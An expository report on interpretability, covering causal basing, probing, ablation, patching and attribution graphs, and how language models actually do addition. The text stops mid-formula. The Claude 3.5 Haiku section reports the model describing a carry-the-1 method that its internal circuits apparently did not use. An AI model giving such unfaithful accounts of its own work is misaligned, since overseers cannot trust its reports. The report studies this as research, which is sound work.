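# Correct answers from language models that bypass the reasoning they represent

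## Reasons, internal representations and the routes to an answer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model will very likely give the correct answer, Austin. The answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, or it may have learned from many pages of text that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to appear near "Austin" and answered without using Texas at all. Researchers can now examine the inside of these networks and, within limits, determine which route a model took. They sometimes find that a model represents the fact that would justify its answer but produces the answer without using that fact.

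People do this too, and philosophers had names for it long before there were language models.

### Having a reason and believing for it

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in the papers and exams of an epistemology course. Both believe they will get an A, Anna because of her results and Barry because he hopes it is true. They have the same belief and equally good evidence for it, yet Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, even if both do get an A.

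Philosophers usually describe this difference using two kinds of justification. A person has *propositional justification* for a belief when she has good reasons for it, whether or not she uses them. Anna and Barry both have that. *Doxastic justification* also requires the belief to be based on those reasons, and only Anna has it. The *basing relation* connects her belief to her exam results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Ye points out that inference also depends on basing, since a person has inferred a conclusion from premises only if she holds the conclusion on the basis of those premises. So the claim that a model *reasoned* its way to an answer is a claim about basing, or something very like it, and the correctness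 of the answer can't settle whether that claim is true.

Asking Anna and Barry why they hold their beliefs may not reveal the difference between them, because Barry may well cite his exam results. A better test is to tell both students that the examiner mixed up the scripts and that they in fact did badly. Anna will drop her belief, but Barry will keep his if it rests only on hope. This is roughly why most philosophers think basing involves causation. A reason for which someone believes something has to explain why they believe it, and the natural explanation is causal.

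A reason can cause someone to act without the person acting for that reason. Donald Davidson gave the standard example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His reason to let go caused him to let go, but he didn't let go *for* that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. According to the philosopher Brewer, the fact that the climber's thought was a reason to let go played no causal role; presumably any equally frightening thought would have loosened his hands. Another diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry reports, is that the climber's movements aren't sensitive to circumstances in the way intentional ones are. Someone letting go on purpose would move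 his fingers differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not. The same problem arises for beliefs, and deviant chains are the most common objection to causal theories of basing.

Davidson's requirement was that "the causal chain must follow the right sort of route", and he thought it hopeless to spell out what "right" means. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends him and adds two warnings. First, an unexpected route is not necessarily deviant, because every course of events departs a little from what anyone planned or expected, and most of these departures are harmless. Second, there is no natural line between normal and deviant chains. Keil compares the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. So even a complete wiring diagram of a brain or a neural network would not show which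 parts were deviant unless someone brought a standard to it.

Whether language models have beliefs is an open question, and the experiments on them don't require an answer. Applied to a model, "belief" is a provisional term for whatever in the model or its output plays the role that Anna's belief plays in her story. A reader who thinks models believe nothing can still ask the causal half of the question, which is whether the evidence represented in the model produced its answer.

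### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out what happens inside these layers. It describes the running vector at each position as the *residual stream*, a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to.

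Each layer has two parts. The *attention* part moves information between positions. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, and then copies in a mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. The second part, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there; much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in these blocks. Both parts add their output to what the stream already contains. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

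h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention has written to it and before its MLP has. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Then it appends that token to the text and starts again.

Because the formula adds each component's output to the stream, something that layer 5 writes is still there at layer 30 unless a later component cancels it, even if nothing downstream reads it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information of this sort. A *route* is a chain of internal causes from prompt to answer, and a *shortcut* is a route that skips the steps that would justify the answer. Addition also lets many components raise the score of the same token, so two different routes can both push towards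 "Austin" in a single pass.

The individual numbers in these vectors mean little by themselves, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, typically directions in the space of possible vectors. A pattern that represents a recognisable property, like "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5", is called a *feature*. Researchers commonly find features by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The sum is approximate and always loses some of the information in the original vector.

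### Four tools, and what they can show

In the rest of this report, a property is *represented* in a model when someone can read it out of the model's internal activity. The model *uses* the representation when it is causally responsible for the answer. We can show this by changing the representation and checking that the answer changes as predicted. Barry's exam results are represented in this sense, because they are in his head and he could recite them, but he doesn't use them.

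**Probes** test whether a model represents a property. A researcher collects the model's internal vectors for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest (true or false statement, noun or verb), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on new inputs suggests that the vectors contain the information, but a powerful enough classifier can work out the property from partial information or rely on something correlated with it, such as word frequency. One check is to train the same classifier on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. A failed probe is little evidence that the information is absent, because it may be in a form too complicated for that classifier. Even a highly accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the property.

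**Ablation** takes something out. With a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, the researcher can take the direction w that the probe found and subtract from the vector h whatever lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The model then finishes its computation with h̃ in place of h. If its performance drops sharply, and removing something else of the same size does not cause a similar drop, the model was relying on what was removed.

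This is the idea behind *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), the standard source for the point that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their surroundings. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. They credit earlier doubts about probes to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Ravichander and colleagues (2020).

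Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing a property hurt BERT's word prediction. Probes identified where phrases begin and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech with about 90% accuracy, and removing that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

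A good part of the drop to 12% accuracy came from general damage to the representation. Removing the part-of-speech information meant deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random directions lowered accuracy to 56%. But when Elazar and colleagues restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered to 93%, which suggests that the labels were most of what BERT had been missing. The phrase-boundary result is also limited, because the information was removed at the end of the network, just before the prediction, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

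In any ablation, an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored what the researcher removed. The model may hold a second copy elsewhere, reach the answer by another route, or rely on backup components that take over when the usual ones are disabled. A changed answer is better evidence that the model used what was removed, provided the ablation disturbed little else. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a useful standard from Ravfogel and colleagues, which is to alter one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and predict the direction of the change in behaviour beforehand.

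**Activation patching** makes it easier to meet that standard because it replaces a representation with another one instead of just deleting it. For example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves its activity at some layer and position. They then run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and paste the saved activity in at the same place. If the model now answers "Rome", the pasted activity carried the city, or something that leads to it, and the rest of the model used it. The experimenter predicted one particular wrong answer and got it, which is much stronger evidence than merely making the model produce nonsense. Researchers usually measure the effect by taking the gap in score between the right answer and a rival, then subtracting the gap with the patch from the gap without it.

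Patching does not show whether the patched component is the only one that matters. A swap that moves the answer partway suggests that something else is contributing. A swap with no effect may have targeted the wrong layer or token, and one that does have an effect may work through a pathway the model would not normally use. To claim the whole mechanism, a researcher has to show that the model no longer gives the answer without the chosen parts and still gives it when everything else is replaced. Small circuits rarely pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour.

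**Attribution graphs** are the most ambitious of the four, and the furthest from the model itself. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first build a stand-in for the model in which readable features replace the MLPs. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. In the graph, the weight on an arrow from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, and a feature's total input is the sum of the weights on its incoming arrows. In one example, a small 18-layer model has to complete the acronym of a made-up National Digital Analytics Group, with the N already in place. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, which meet in features that promote "DAG".

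Such a picture shows candidate routes from one end to the other, including routes nobody thought to look for, but it describes the stand-in rather than the original model. Running on its own, the best stand-in for that 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. For a single prompt, the team adds correction terms that make the output match exactly, but a matching output does not guarantee a matching mechanism. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can trace what information moved from one word to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" hardly matters, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its real influence runs through attention, which the graph can't show. They also prune heavily, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and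 reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by suppressing or boosting features and comparing the effects with what the graph predicts. The effects mostly agree with the predictions.

### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tools to one case. The researchers gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and told it to answer "True" or "False" *incorrectly*. Even under this instruction, a probe for truth, a single direction in the residual stream at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The model therefore represented truth, but this result doesn't show which parts of that representation its answer depended on.

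They used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors at that layer into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and once by how sensitive the model's own preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. Twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings, which is far more than chance would give but still a small minority.

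Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a well-formed "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not due to a general breakdown in its output. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading several times as much as removing the shared ones. Selecting features by the probe's weights alone would therefore have picked out features that strongly affect the probe but have relatively little effect on the model's answers.

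The model's representation of truth affected some of its answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's entire direction, 18% of answers flipped. Removing 16 features, chosen for how strongly they activate as well as how they line up with the probe, flipped nearly 18% too. A representation can affect answers even if many of the features that make it readable have little effect. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so the removals did not make the model honest.

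This small study tested one model at one layer on one task. The gap also narrowed in a stricter test, which ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The flip rate was then 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The results support little beyond the order of the three groups, which held up across repetitions.

### Bypass, parallel routes and reasons that work in the wrong way

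A model can give a correct answer and represent the evidence for it without the answer coming simply from that evidence. This can happen in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because the output looks the same in each.

In a *bypass*, as in Barry's case, the model represents the evidence it would need but reaches its answer by a shortcut, so the evidence plays no causal part. A failed ablation is weak support for a bypass, for the reasons above. The case is much stronger if swapping in contrary evidence also leaves the answer unchanged, and stronger still if someone finds the shortcut and shows that the answer changes with it.

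With *parallel routes*, both the evidence and something else contribute to the answer. Anna, for example, might rely on her exam results and also be hopeful by temperament. Sometimes the answer needs both routes because each supplies a part that the other lacks. In other cases, called *overdetermination*, either route would have been enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on basing illustrates overdetermination with a five-legged table that would stand on its four corner legs or on the central one. Overdetermination can make ablation results misleading. If the central leg is removed, the table stays up, but it doesn't follow that the leg was carrying no weight. An experimenter who removes only the evidence, still gets the right answer and reports a bypass may have made the same mistake. To avoid it, experimenters can remove each route separately and then both together.

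The climber's case is the hardest to detect, because the evidence does cause the answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a proof is correct, and the proof contains an error. The model represents the error internally, and this representation makes negative words more likely in general, so the model answers "No", which happens to be right. Erasing the representation would remove the "No", so by the ordinary test the model used it. But if the model were asked whether the proof contains an error, the same bias would produce "No" again, this time wrongly. This invented example shows why experimenters sometimes need to change the question as well as the evidence.

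## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", it answers 95. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues published an attribution graph for that answer, and the same team asked the model how it got the answer. The model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, but the graph shows a different method.

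Addition suits this kind of work because researchers can check a feature on every case. Someone who labels a feature "Texas" has seen only a sample of the texts that activate it and must assume the rest are similar. Two numbers from 0 to 99 make only 10,000 addition problems, and the team ran all of them on Haiku, which answered every one correctly.

### Operand plots

For each feature the team drew an *operand plot*, a grid of 100 by 100 cells with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell's colour shows how active the feature is on that sum, measured at the equals sign, where the model must produce its answer. A feature that is active whenever the first number ends in 6, whatever the second number is, gives parallel stripes. A feature for sums near 92 gives a diagonal band, because all the pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal. A feature that is active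 only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 gives dots spaced ten cells apart in both directions.

The plots exposed some mistakes. The team had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", based on the numbers that came after it in ordinary text. It actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7 plus 8.

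### An estimate and a last digit

The graph for 36+59 starts with features for the rough size of the two numbers and features for their last digits. One path then estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds "the sum is near 92". These labels don't quite agree; the researchers wrote them by hand, and each feature responds to a range of numbers. Another path makes a similar but more precise estimate.

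A separate path handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Late in the network, the estimate and the last digit together activate features for a sum ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. Almost nothing in the network represents the full answer before the last few layers.

Why does the model need a lookup feature at all, when it could go straight from the two digits to their sum? Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument that it can't. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If those inputs are separate facts about the two numbers a and b, the quantity that has to be positive looks like this:

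f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,

where u and v are the contributions of each number and c is a constant. Now suppose a single feature meant "the sum is 5". It would have to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because the same terms appear on both sides. If both quantities on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. The model therefore needs a step in between. It has features for particular pairs of digits, and a later feature collects the pairs that give the same last digit, so that 6+9 and 7+8 both feed "say a number ending in 5". In effect it has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

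An estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5, together with the sum's last digit, is enough to determine the answer. The following example illustrates why, but no one has found these steps in the model. Suppose the estimate is 92. The sum must then be a whole number from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. This works for any estimate that close, because different whole numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. It can fail if the error is exactly 5, since 87 and 97 are equally far from 92 and both end in 7.

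The illustration also shows how the model can get the tens digit right without working out that 6+9 produces a 1 to carry. Adding the columns and forgetting to carry gives 85, which also ends in 5. But 85 is 7 away from the estimate, so the estimate excludes it.

Some of the model's features raise the scores of numbers close to the correct sum, while others, working in parallel, raise the scores of numbers ending in 5. The number 95 gets both increases, and the model needs both to reach the answer. It probably has nothing like a list of candidates that gets shorter.

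### Interventions on the two routes

If that is right, disrupting one path should change only its part of the answer. The team tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity, a stronger intervention than removing them. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the whole last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path.

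The safer reading is that suppression changed only the last digit of the answer. The 98 is what the model would get if it added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. But then suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6+6, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such numerology.

Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. This fits the illustration well, because five consecutive numbers all have different last digits. For this sum at least, the rest of the network seems to narrow the range enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

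Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the team holds attention fixed here too, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost bound to match the graph. The effects further along are the informative ones, such as when a change to an input digit alters the final answer but not the estimate. The researchers also often had to push features well past zero before the output changed, and they chose the layers where the effect was largest. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. So the model uses both routes, but something else may contribute too.

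The best evidence for the lookup feature comes from text with no plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was active in academic citations too, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model had to supply the year. *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. As with the Colosseum and Rome, they could work out the wrong answer in advance, in this case because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

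The output of such a feature can also be an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the model correctly gives 27. The features for 4+5 make the response "9" more likely, but they also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

Haiku 3.5 is an old model, and its successors may add differently. Public traces of newer Claude models doing arithmetic are hard to find. In August 2025, Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* still used Haiku 3.5 to study how a persona changes a model's replies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the tools used in its alignment assessment, so Anthropic has used the method on newer models. But RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of Anthropic's interpretability work, has no later title about addition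 up to July 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum, so the features are not unique to Claude.

### How wrong is the model's account?

The researchers also asked Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to describe briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1) to make 9. They drew a new graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the mismatch between Haiku's description and its computation.

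Part of the reply is nearly accurate. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 separately to get the final 5. But the lookup supplies only "ends in 5", not 15, so there is no 1 to carry. The rest of the reply has no counterpart in the graph. There, the tens digit comes from the approximate sizes of 36 and 59, whereas the reply describes adding 3, 5 and a carried 1.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written explanation is faithful only if its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, no important cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. They class 36+59 as one of the "latent shortcuts", whose explanations are typically incomplete, and call such explanations "lossy, not false". That seems too generous for this case. The reply leaves out the estimate, but it also describes carrying a 1, and if the graph is right,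 the model didn't do that.

The graph could be wrong about the absence of a carry. The stand-in for Haiku has a normalised error of about 22%, and what it misses could include a carry. The argument about lookup features doesn't rule one out either, because a single feature can compute a threshold on a sum, such as whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. Such a feature would appear in an operand plot as a small triangle repeated in every ten-by-ten block. The routes that Ameisen and colleagues describe contain no such feature, which is decent evidence against a carry but not proof.

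Evidence from other models is mixed. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers trained only on arithmetic compute carries that an experimenter can switch on and off. In larger language models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found signs that separate mechanisms handle carries and digits. The most useful comparison is Dalton's study of the open model Olmo-3-7B, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). Probes could read the carry from the model's internal activity, but Dalton could not reliably control the answer by changing the carry there. He chose pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit. In the final version of the model, the more successful method produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs, and simple activation patching produced it for none.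 Dalton cautions that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or assumed the wrong kind of representation.

Olmo did seem to use carries that it had *written down*. Dalton let the model work through a sum in text and then blocked its attention to particular steps. In the final version of Olmo, blocking the steps about carrying disturbed what followed more than blocking comparable random steps did. If Haiku had written out the columns before answering, "I carried the 1" might have been a true account of how it got to 95. But it answered in one word and then described a method it had not used.

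The method still gave the right answer on all 10,000 sums. A close enough estimate and the correct last digit together leave only one possible answer, so the method's steps justify 95, though they are unfamiliar. Whether the method could count as deviant depends on the standard applied. A teacher who wanted to see the carry might object, but plenty of people check their sums in more or less this way.

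The model's reply is evidence that it doesn't know how it adds, which is a separate question from whether it can add. A pocket calculator adds correctly without being able to explain how, and a pupil who copied 95 from a neighbour may still be able to recite the school method correctly.

### What models can report about their own computations

The Anthropic team attributes the mismatch to Haiku having learned to explain addition by one process and to do it by another. It learned to explain addition by imitating texts in which people describe carrying the 1. The circuits that do the adding formed as training adjusted the model's weights to improve its predictions, and no text describes them. Neither process makes the explanation match the circuits. A model that added in a quite different way would presumably have learned to give the same explanation.

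A model's explanation may still sometimes match what it did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models through training and compared how well they made a decision with how faithfully they reported on it. Faithful reports lagged far behind good decisions, then appeared quite suddenly. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably hadn't caused them.

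An accurate report doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, since a model can correctly say that it is a transformer because it was trained to say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets further conditions. The report must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already produced. The model must also recognize the state internally before putting it into words. Haiku's account of the carry fails the accuracy requirement. But even if swapping the lookup feature changed the answer to 98 and the model's explanation changed to match, the new explanation wouldn't meet Lindsey's conditions if the model had simply read the 98 and made up an explanation to fit.

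Lindsey tested whether models can detect changes to their internal activity by adding the pattern for a known concept and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. In one trial the concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time, and only when the pattern was added at the right layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and accepts that other details in the reports may be invented. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents some evidence that particular internal components affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it places it.

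Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that results like these show models monitoring themselves. In Lindsey's design, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so his 20% figure stands, but it is less clear whether those models detected the injection or only that something was unusual.

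They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the labels didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the most common label. So the models could have predicted the labels from the text, without monitoring their internal activity. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight open models and included sham runs in which nothing changed. None of the eight reported the alterations well enough to be useful for detecting them.

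The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. A model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Yet when models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, their judgments match their own internal probabilities no better than they match those of other models. Anthropic's summary of work published in July 2026, relayed by RSS Parrot, describes Claude as having a small set of representations that it can report on and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath, which could explain the mixed results. The addition features may well belong to the automatic part, though that is a guess.

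If models don't describe themselves well by default, perhaps they can be taught to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe what activates its features, predict what happens when someone patches its activity, and say which parts of a prompt affected its answer. Its descriptions of features it hadn't seen in training scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Prompting the model without this training scored 40, even counting the best of five attempts. Qwen3-8B, from a different model family, scored 70 after the same training. The gap between Llama and Qwen was much wider on raw activity, which was further from the training examples. There, Llama scored 50 and Qwen scored 21 on a different measure.

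Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but similar internals may be enough, since Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, described the target's features just as well as the target did. The researchers also gave the model the feature as an input and asked what it meant, which is easier than noticing a feature while doing a sum. The reference answers came from interpretability tools, which can miss things. A model that learned to describe its addition from graphs like Haiku's would leave out the carry, even if it really used one and the graphs had missed it.

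*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on the model's own account of itself. One network is trained to turn a model's internal activity into text, and a second to rebuild the activity from that text. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the pair scores better the closer the rebuilt activity is to the original. This rewards text that preserves information about the activity, a requirement that ordinary explanations of 36+59 don't have to meet. Researchers would still need to intervene on the activity to find out which parts of the description correspond to something that helped produce the answer, 95.

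## Addition in open-weight models: rules of thumb, rotations and carries

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so much of the work on how language models add has used *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can read and change every neuron in these models directly, without using a stand-in for the network. Two of the best-known studies seem to disagree about how the models add, though neither found the column method that children learn at school. One found many simple rules, and the other found something closer to turning the hands of a clock.

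### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by memorising answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, mostly the smaller one, Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. These models treat a whole number as a single token, up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B, so they have to produce an answer such as 158 in one step.

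The team first used activation patching to find the components that matter. They replaced one component's activity in a run on "226 − 68 =" with its activity from an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. They did this for every MLP and attention head at every position, using 100 problems for each of the four basic operations. The few attention heads that mattered each copied information from a single position to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in the second half of the network accounted for most of the remaining effect. When the team set everything outside this circuit of attention heads and MLPs to its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the top score.

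About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of that performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, much as Ameisen and colleagues later did for Haiku, and most of the plots showed a rule that a person could state. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or in a certain range. Neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers often don't raise any answer's score directly, but supply information to later layers. The team wrote a program to compare the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems that a given rule covers, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. By that measure, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

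Each rule slightly raises the scores of many numbers, not just 158. The range neuron raises 158, but also 157 and 159. A rule about even results would raise 158 and 160 but not 159. The right answer ends up with the highest score because the most rules raise it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", since the order of the rules doesn't matter.

To test whether the model used the rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type and gave the model problems that the rule covered. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. The model still got most of the problems right because several rules cover each one, and the remaining rules still push towards the right answer. A better experiment switched off neurons from *all* the rules that covered a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of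 randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less. The same held for versions of Pythia saved earlier in training, back to the first that was any good at arithmetic. So the rules don't seem to have replaced some other method that the model learned first.

The account explains mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it fails when too few rules cover a problem. The total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, but this does little to explain why the model fails on them.

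Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues applied the idea to a different task in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026). They asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences between metric lengths. The true difference in size, which can be found by converting both lengths to the same unit, explained 69%. Changing the parts of the model's activity that represent these cues also shifted its answers. A larger number of a larger unit is always more, so the cues are sufficient when they agree. The models make most of their mistakes on close pairs where the cues conflict, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m, and so can't determine which quantity is larger.

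### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent the numbers themselves. In February 2025 they reported that GPT-J represents a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, so 6, 16 and 36 coincide. On a circle with period 2, all the even numbers are at one point and all the odd numbers are opposite. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, and the researchers call their version with four circles a generalised helix:

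helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the data, maps these nine numbers to the model's long internal vectors.

A curve can fit a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix's reconstruction of the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activity and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. So GPT-J does use something very like the helix when it adds.

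Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Here is 36 + 59 on each of the four circles:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95, or 195 |

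The linear part of the helix can separate 95 from 195. In principle the largest circle makes the other three redundant, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The largest circle therefore gives the rough size and the smaller ones correct the details, which is close to how Haiku splits the calculation. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1. Adding 6 and 9 on the circle with period 10 takes more than one full turn and ends at 5, and the model doesn't need to count the turns.

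The same thing can be done without angles, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) · cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) · sin(2πb/T).

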